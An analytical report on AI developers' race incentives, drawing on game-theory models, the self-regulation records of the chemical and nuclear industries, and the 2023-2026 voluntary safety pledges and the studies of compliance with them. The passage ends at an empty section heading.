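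A competitor clause is a term in a safety framework that makes a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted one. In an assurance game, such a clause can make it safer to promise to wait. If A can follow B quickly enough to get 3 instead of 1, it risks nothing by waiting. But in the original prisoner's dilemma, a clause that lets A judge whether B has shipped also lets A cheat, by falsely claiming that B has shipped and then shipping alone to collect 8. When every developer has such a clause, one careless release may also free all the others from their duties.

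### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme case, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

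When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If μ is 1 and enmity is at its highest, two teams choose 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80% chance. A team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous. If enmity falls by half, the risk disappears with two teams but only falls to 60% with five.

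The race becomes more dangerous as teams learn about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, there is no risk when neither team knows either capability. The chance of disaster is about 33% when each team knows only its own capability. It rises to about 42% when both teams know both, because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead.

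These percentages aren't forecasts, because μ and e have no agreed real-world values. The assumption of a single finish line is also doubtful. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be an endless race to stay ahead, and the steady release of new models in 2026 looks more like that.

The finding about the number of teams has more support. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and increases the risk of catastrophe if one of them succeeds. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though success has a negative expected value for them. Mergers and commitment devices can help in some conditions, though competition law may limit what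 rivals can do together.

### Who suffers if the model is unsafe

The original game left out the damage that an unsafe model might do. Suppose this damage lowers a developer's payoff by h on average. If only the developer that ships bears this loss, it works like a fine that always applies, and when h exceeds 2, holding is better whatever the rival does.

Now suppose the damage hits both developers whenever at least one of them ships. If B ships, A can't avoid the loss. It gets 1 − h by holding and 3 − h by shipping, so it ships, however large h is. If B holds, A gets 8 − h by shipping and 6 by holding, so it holds once h exceeds 2. Shared harm can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but it can't make holding A's best choice whatever B does. Greater harm does lower the probability of B holding that A needs to see before it holds too, which is 2/h. That probability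 is two-thirds when h is 3 and 20% when h is 10.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the first to deploy gains a large advantage, and the players race as if the risk didn't exist, no matter how big the catastrophe. The simple game gives the same result if each developer is sure the other will ship.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) makes the opposite assumption about harm. In its model, pairs of developers race for a large prize, and an unsafe developer moves faster but may lose everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy strategies that have earned others high payoffs, rather than calculate the best one. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, safe development is better for the developers as a group once the risk of losing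 everything exceeds about 33%. But copying favours safe development only once that risk exceeds about 78%.

Han and colleagues then let the developers sign a pact to develop safely, which takes effect only if both sign. If a signatory cheats, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes also loses some speed itself. Developers who don't sign can take risks without punishment. The pact makes unsafe development less common in the range where copying would otherwise favour it, without discouraging fast development where the risk is low. When punishing slows the partner nearly as much as the cheater, though, some developers sign and cheat.

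This is encouraging for voluntary rules, but only signing is voluntary in the model. A signatory that cheats can't waive its own penalty, whereas a developer with an ordinary safety framework often can. Real companies also have few lawful ways to slow a rival down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheater's public reputation, but that would work only if outsiders could see the breach.

The low-risk range also needs careful interpretation. *To regulate or not* (2019) first presented the baseline model, in which only the unsafe developer bears the risk. The best outcome for the two developers could still be terrible for a hospital if an attacker used the winning model to break into its network.

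*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how high a purely private risk may have to be before developers choose safety. The race lasts nine rounds on average, according to the rules in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), and an unsafe round moves a developer 1.5 steps instead of one. Two developers that are always safe earn 59 each. A developer that is always unsafe earns 121.6 against an always-safe rival if it escapes disaster. If these are the only two strategies, mutual safety is stable once an unsafe developer's chance of losing everything reaches 51.5%, but mutual unsafe development also remains stable up to 92.1%. Between these figures, the developers are in an assurance game. At a 60% risk, the payoffs imply that a developer should play safe only if it thinks there is at least a 68% chance that its rival will too.

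### Slowing down together

A developer can also slow down without stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate below their top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at top speed or keep pace with safety research.

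When the risk is low, firms that start level can't sustain pacing. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at all times is not. The boundaries depend on the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them (β), and the speed of safety research as a share of top speed (g). Only racing is stable when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is roughly what each firm gains when both grow faster. Racing stops being stable when the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which also includes the advantage of not falling behind.

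In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level would each earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both pace themselves, and about 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races earns 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up, so it races, although both firms would prefer to pace themselves.

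A high shared risk can rule out racing here, though it couldn't make holding best in the simple game, because here the risk depends on the most advanced model. A leader that slows down makes the world safer for a while even if its rival keeps going. In the simple game, A's restraint does nothing to reduce the harm once B ships. A leader therefore has more reason to wait than a developer that is level with its rival or behind it.

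Faster safety research makes it easier for the firms to pace themselves, because they give up less growth by doing so, but it doesn't solve the problem on its own. In a version of the model where risk rises steadily with how far the firms are ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm can develop a stronger model for some time before its rival finds out. The firm may then build a lead that later retaliation can't remove, so at intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough. They suggest that rivals could find out sooner through embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees.

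This recommendation seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams race only once, so a team can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to detect a breach and respond. The case for transparency therefore looks stronger for a series of ordinary releases than for a release that could settle the whole race, where Armstrong and colleagues' warning is more relevant.

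Even in an ongoing race, partial transparency can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can never restart development once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If detection is slow, they may race until disaster. But faster detection also means that a firm gives up less by waiting for its rival to stop first. When each firm has moderate trust that its rival is willing to stop, better monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop at once, and only a further improvement restores it. When that trust is low enough, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.

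### Which game the developers are in

Most of these models leave out some consequences of shipping early. Staff may resign, customers may leave, and victims may sue. If together these lower a developer's payoff by more than 2 in the original game, it will hold without any promise. Askell and colleagues think drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them pay for enough of the harm. They don't believe that AI companies care only about profit, but they assume it in their analysis to examine a bad case.

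The same pressures are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and many of the people at risk aren't customers. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company is worth. Reputation and liability may therefore deter small, visible failures much better than the rare disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

Being first may also be worth less than the models assume. Later entrants can learn from a pioneer's mistakes, and a leader may be able to pause without being overtaken. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause by one of two competing countries, estimates that the leader could pause for about 12 months before the follower overtook it. That figure isn't independent evidence, because the model is calibrated to a follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Companies that launch competing flagship models within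 days of one another probably have much less time.

Several developers describe their position as an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so," and report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." In 2018, OpenAI had made a conditional promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

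These statements are weak evidence about which game the developers are in. A company in a prisoner's dilemma has just as much reason to say it would wait if the others did, because if they believe it and hold, it can ship and get 8 instead of 3. A better test would be to ask each developer to accept a large fine for shipping while its rivals hold. A developer that prefers to wait with the others would lose nothing by agreeing, but one that hoped to take advantage of their restraint would lose the chance to gain from it.

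## Two older industries that wrote their own rules: chemicals and nuclear power

Economic models can show when companies would follow a shared rule, but nobody can measure the payoffs for AI. In two older American industries, chemicals and nuclear power, companies wrote their own safety rules after a disaster and followed them long enough to leave a record.

### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

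In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Except near the plants, people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company could do little for its reputation by improving only its own plants.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body with about 180 members, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The rules were mostly procedural. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no target, so a company could arguably comply by cutting only minor waste, such as office paper.

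Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law often limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

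### Did members clean up faster?

A programme like this can suffer from adverse selection, meaning it attracts the members it least wants, because they gain most from joining and outsiders can't tell them from better members. A heavy polluter benefits more than a clean company from a label that makes the two look alike, and after an accident the polluter can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Once the polluter has joined and outside pressure has eased, it may put less effort into cleaning up.

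Other researchers expected the programme to work without penalties, because members could learn from each other at workshops and gradually adopt new norms, and executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers.

King and Lenox tested these predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. American plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year, and the study used the reports from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

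King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

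In 1990, companies were more likely to be members if they were large, had high emissions for their size and sector, operated in dirtier sectors, or had names that business students recognised. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of comparable non-members, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8. Before any adjustment, the two groups improved at almost the same rate. The gap appears after adjusting for members' worse starting point, because heavy polluters generally improved faster than clean companies.

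The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. From 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members may well have become much cleaner, but there is no sign that the programme made them reduce emissions faster.

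King and Lenox conclude that Responsible Care fell victim to opportunism because it had no explicit penalties. The membership figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the trade association dated from 1872 and most of the 1990 members had presumably joined before the programme existed. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they were also dirtier than companies that stayed out. But a heavy polluter might join because it has the most to learn. Members' slow improvement afterwards makes it more likely that they joined for cover than to learn, or at least suggests that they didn't learn much.

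Comparing members with non-members could also understate what the programme achieved. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention to companies outside it, which then cleaned up faster.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper on 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. If Dow faced local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, the whole company would be more likely to join, including its plant in Louisiana, but the pressure in New Jersey would be no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. Using this kind of pressure on a company's other plants, they found that membership didn't reduce pollution per employee on average. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7–9%, and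 their later estimates were larger. The two studies agree that membership brought no measurable benefit, but the evidence that it did harm is less consistent.

### Adding outside certification

Compulsory outside checks seemed the obvious remedy. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. From 2005, every member had to have independent auditors examine its headquarters and plants, and had to renew its certificate every three years.

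Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that making certification compulsory had no statistically discernible effect on members' emissions relative to non-members'. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. The two studies share two authors and much of their method, so they aren't fully independent, and both could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not a large one.

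The most likely reason is that a company with modest environmental goals could pass the audit. Vidovic and colleagues explain in an earlier draft that a company had to show it had a system for setting those goals and reviewing its progress, but it didn't have to reach any particular level of emissions. Certification may also have come too late to add much, because by 2002 the law already covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

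Certifying procedures can be useful, though. Vidovic and colleagues cite two of the more systematic studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard. Both found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others did. That standard doesn't set emission levels either, so the difference in results between the two programs remains partly unexplained.

### Inspections and grades for nuclear plants

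In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel that President Carter had appointed, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to enforce the law.

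INPO sends teams of about 20 people to inspect plants. It reports its findings to the company and then grades every plant at a conference of utility chief executives, as Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes. An executive whose plant does poorly gets the grade in front of peers who know how hard the job is and whose own companies would suffer from an accident at the plant.

The inspectors were also hard to fool. In an account for the Naval Submarine League, a former INPO chief executive recalls that by about 1990 the institute employed 65 people from the US Navy's nuclear programme, more than 20 of whom had commanded a nuclear submarine or cruiser.

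Insurance can add a financial penalty to a poor grade. In 2010, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, which might share its evaluations with insurers as well as regulators (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can charge a badly run company higher premiums, so the company pays for poor safety every year and not just in the rare year when it has a serious accident.

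The standard account of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed. Interviews can show how inspections changed managers' behaviour, but they can't show how much safer INPO made the plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't.

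### Asleep at Peach Bottom

INPO was at its most persistent with Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a chronology of INPO's dealings with the plant. Austin, then the company's president, forwarded it to the regulator (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, 5. Managers were defensive, so Pate wrote to the chief executive and then met him privately. The regulator's leaders also met the chief executive to express concern. In October 1986, INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

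On 31 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigators heard allegations that nearly all the control-room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO had identified bad management more than two years before the shutdown. But Pate's chronology first mentions sleeping operators in its entry for the shutdown, so its inspectors apparently missed the most alarming symptom.

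INPO kept pressing after the plant closed. When it gave Peach Bottom another 5 in September 1987, the chief executive asked why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. The company also resisted letting INPO read its investigation files, and gave way only after Pate insisted. Pate then took the matter to the board in a letter marked private and confidential. Austin admitted to the regulator that the company's efforts "obviously did not correct the root causes". According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, he resigned five days later, after INPO's criticisms had become public. The group also cites a reported loss of $58 million from the shutdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) said its fine was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility.

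Private warnings from both INPO and the regulator therefore failed for more than two years. INPO's letter came nine months after the shutdown and so can't have caused it, but the letter helped show the board and the public that the problem extended beyond a few sleepy operators.

### Why INPO had more force than Responsible Care

Both industries had a reason to act together, because an accident at one company damaged the others in its industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling notes that the reaction to Three Mile Island kept the US nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, even though the accident was contained. But chemical companies had also suffered together after Bhopal, so shared damage alone can't explain the difference between the two industries. King and Lenox argue that the chemical companies were protecting a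 shared reputation, which a trade association can improve through publicity without reducing pollution. Nuclear operators had more to fear, since another accident might have closed their plants.

Nuclear operators also competed much less than chemical companies, because government regulation limited competition between utilities. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs had little reason to fear losing customers to another, and a well-run utility could help a struggling one without strengthening a rival. There were fewer companies than in chemicals, which made it easier to notice which ones weren't doing their share.

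The regulator behind INPO probably mattered most. Rees called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored INPO knew that the institute could report its findings to the commission, which had the power to close the plant. By 2000 INPO had made two such reports. In terms of the earlier game with penalties, INPO raised the chance of detection and the regulator supplied the fine. Chemical companies had a regulator too, but it didn't enforce Responsible Care's codes, so a company could neglect any code that went beyond the law without risking a government penalty.

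A regulator is less useful if it depends on the industry for its standards. In offshore oil, the American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for the industry and wrote safety standards, many of which the US government adopted as regulations. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributes the gap to differences in culture and regulation, though working conditions may account for some of it.

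Finally, INPO sent its own inspectors into the plants, whereas Responsible Care originally relied on companies to assess themselves. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both investigate a company and impose penalties. INPO could investigate but relied on others to impose penalties. The auditors who later certified chemical companies also had access, but they had no required emissions level to hold companies to.

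### How AI developers compare

AI developers share some of the damage from each other's failures. If one company's model helped cause a catastrophe, governments might restrict every frontier developer, and the public might not care whose model it was. But after a smaller failure, a rival can profit by taking the company's customers. Unlike AI developers, the chemical and nuclear companies wrote their rules after a disaster had shown them what they stood to lose.

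The nuclear industry's low level of competition doesn't carry over to AI, because a developer that holds a model back can lose customers to its rivals. INPO took executives from other utilities along to Peach Bottom as advisers, but an AI developer would be reluctant to show its unreleased models to a rival's engineers. But only a few companies lead the field, which makes it easier for them to watch each other. They could also share reports of accidents and near misses without revealing how they train their models. Developers in other countries might still stay outside any such arrangement, and INPO never had to restrain a foreign competitor.

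AI developers' voluntary rules have only partial regulatory backing. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that violates its own framework can also be breaking the law. Responsible Care's codes had less legal backing than that in the 1990s. But the law doesn't let an outsider stop a release, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep Peach Bottom shut until it was satisfied. The threat of later punishment may deter a company that expects to survive an accident, but it can't recall weights the company has already published.

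Inspection with access is the easiest condition for AI developers to meet voluntarily. An evaluator can rerun a test on an identical copy of a model, which should be simpler than detecting that a reactor operator has been sleeping on duty. Published compliance scores can embarrass AI firms that lag behind, much as INPO's grades do in nuclear power, but scorers who see only public documents may reward good paperwork, as Responsible Care's auditors could. Knowing what to look for is harder, because nobody has experience of developing frontier models safely that compares with the years INPO's former submarine commanders had spent around well-run reactors.

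## Joint pledges signed with governments, 2023 to 2026

INPO could report a stubborn nuclear operator to a regulator with the power to close its plant. AI developers' own rules have no close equivalent to this enforcement, but since 2023 developers have made three sets of safety promises jointly with governments: with the White House in 2023, with Britain and South Korea in 2024, and with the White House again in September 2026. Such a promise could be harder to break than one a company makes on its own, because the government may notice the breach and can respond with a law. But it will have little effect on release decisions if it doesn't specify what a developer must do when a model is ready, or if nobody checks that the developer has done it.

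### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and audio, and publish reports on what their models can do. They also promised to support research on AI's risks to society and on problems such as climate change.

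Two of the eight commitments in the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, apply directly to a release. A company must red-team every major new public release by having people attack the model to find out what harm it could do. The company must also publish a report on its safety tests, though it may leave out details that would be irresponsible to disclose.

Neither commitment specifies what a company must do about a bad result. Ee and O'Brien pointed this out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* when the first companies signed. Companies did not have to brief their senior people on red-team results before they decided whether to release a model, or let outside experts test the final version instead of an earlier one. The companies said they would release weights "only when intended", but gave no rule for deciding when to release them. A company could therefore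 find that its model helps people make biological weapons, report the finding and release the model anyway, without breaking either commitment.

The commitments also cover fewer releases than they seem to. Those signed in July applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so they did not cover a model that matched GPT-4 without surpassing it. Those signed in September applied to models more powerful than the company's own best, which includes a follower's new flagship but not the smaller models sold alongside it.

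Nobody was responsible for judging compliance, and companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the prospect of regulation was the nearest thing to a sanction. Regulation became less likely when Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep their commitments, and only a handful answered publicly. Inflection said that its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

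### What sixteen companies could show for it

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses what the companies had done by the end of 2024. It breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

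The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits their scores for individual companies.) Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the US government. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is misleading because half the companies made no image or audio models and had nothing to label.

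The results most relevant to releases are mixed. Every company had described what its models could do, as expected, since such descriptions help sell the models. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming had covered all the areas of risk on the White House's list.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that did the work without disclosing it scored the same as one that did nothing. The companies had never promised to publish what they did, apart from the reports on their models, and they have good reason not to explain how they guard their weights. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators on weight security, so complete secrecy can't have been necessary. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety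 organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The July 2023 signers scored 69.0% on average and the September signers 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports this explanation, because it signed in July but scored only 37%, below the September average. The other six July signers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and had the six highest scores. One company isn't much evidence, but being a large developer that already published safety research probably mattered more than signing early.

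A company can score 80% by listing things it would have done anyway. If companies did this, the scores are weak evidence of whether the pledge changed their behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories to future pledges report after, say, six months on what they have done to meet each commitment, so that outsiders can see whether they have done anything new.

### The Seoul promise not to deploy

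In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) goes much further on releases than the White House commitments did. Each company must set thresholds at which a model's risks, unless reduced, would be intolerable. It also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below those thresholds. The promise has no explicit exception for a company whose rivals have gone ahead.

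The developers kept nearly all of the four powers. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed them. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models and its compliance. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, although California and the European Union have since made some framework promises enforceable. The only real limit is on the power to change the rules, because a company that revises its approach must publish the change and its reasons.

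### Who published a framework

The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A list that METR kept in early 2025 includes frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies, though xAI's was only a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the other seven better show what the pledge achieved. Some of those seven companies might have written a framework anyway, but seven new documents in nine months is more visible change than followed the White House commitments.

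Publishing a framework didn't necessarily fulfil the pledge. Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked each company against every part of the pledge. It concluded that most had fallen short on at least one part, including Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which hadn't (announced in *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

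Four more companies joined after the summit, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute still had none ten months after the deadline, and neither did two of the later signers, 01.AI and Minimax. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names these six but doesn't mention the two remaining companies, IBM and Samsung. The commitments set no consequences for companies that failed to meet them. A developer could also avoid the embarrassment of a missed deadline by not signing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, had never signed.

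### Grading the frameworks

In a study at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, covering how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and governs the whole process. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and the lowest score was Cohere's 8%.

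These numbers look worse than they are, because the criteria adapt practices that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational. It comes from an earlier paper that one of them led, so they are grading companies against their own group's idea of good practice. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The rankings depend heavily on what the grader counts. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, covers a wider range of safety work and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

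A company that copied the best provision anyone had on each criterion would score 54%. At least one company had already made each of these promises, so a company with the median score could triple it without devising anything new. Copying might be harder than it sounds, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belonged to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders. A company whose models are nowhere near dangerous gives up little by promising a strict response to danger.

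Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they make go/no-go decisions, the strongest part of their decision-making, but every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms an outsider could check. Most frameworks give considerable detail about who decides but very little about how much risk is too much. This is a problem for the Seoul pledge, whose central promise is to stop at a threshold, and under which it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed one.

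Some companies also define their thresholds by comparison with what rivals have released. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Suppose Meta tests a model that could automate a major cyberattack when no other available model can. Its framework would require Meta to hold the model back unless the company could reduce the risk. If a rival then released an equally capable model, Meta's would no longer meet the threshold, even though its test results hadn't changed. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind's framework has similarly let the company justify a deployment by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

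The Seoul text seems to permit this, because it lets companies consider "other relevant risk factors" when they set thresholds. It can also be sensibly defended, since if a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, holding back a second model with the same capability may put the developer at a serious disadvantage and protect nobody. But this adds an exception for rivals to a promise that had none, and each company's release makes it easier for the next company to justify its own by comparison.

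Stelling and colleagues graded what the frameworks contain, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Their scores predate the February 2026 third version of Anthropic's policy, which they mention in a later revision of the paper but didn't grade.

### Two disputed releases

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds in that draft on cybersecurity tests. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, published in August, but kept a numerical limit for biology questions. It also replaced "would" with "may" in several places and changed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards into an option to share documents with them.

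The Seoul text requires a company to publish its reasons when it changes its approach. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for xAI's changes, although a draft may not bind anyone and xAI may have had good technical reasons for dropping the thresholds. They found the same problem at Google DeepMind. Version 2.0 of its framework set a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to tell whom to hold responsible.

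Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

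The commitments require signatories to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be publicly transparent about how they are carrying out the pledge, but they set no deadline for publishing the results. If Google finished its tests before the release, a late report probably didn't violate their wording. The parliamentarians' complaint was still reasonable, because calling a publicly available model "experimental" doesn't make it any safer, and for three weeks outsiders had no model card against which to check Google's claims. The commitments gave nobody the job of ruling on the complaint, so they left the dispute unresolved.

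### The White House Accord of September 2026

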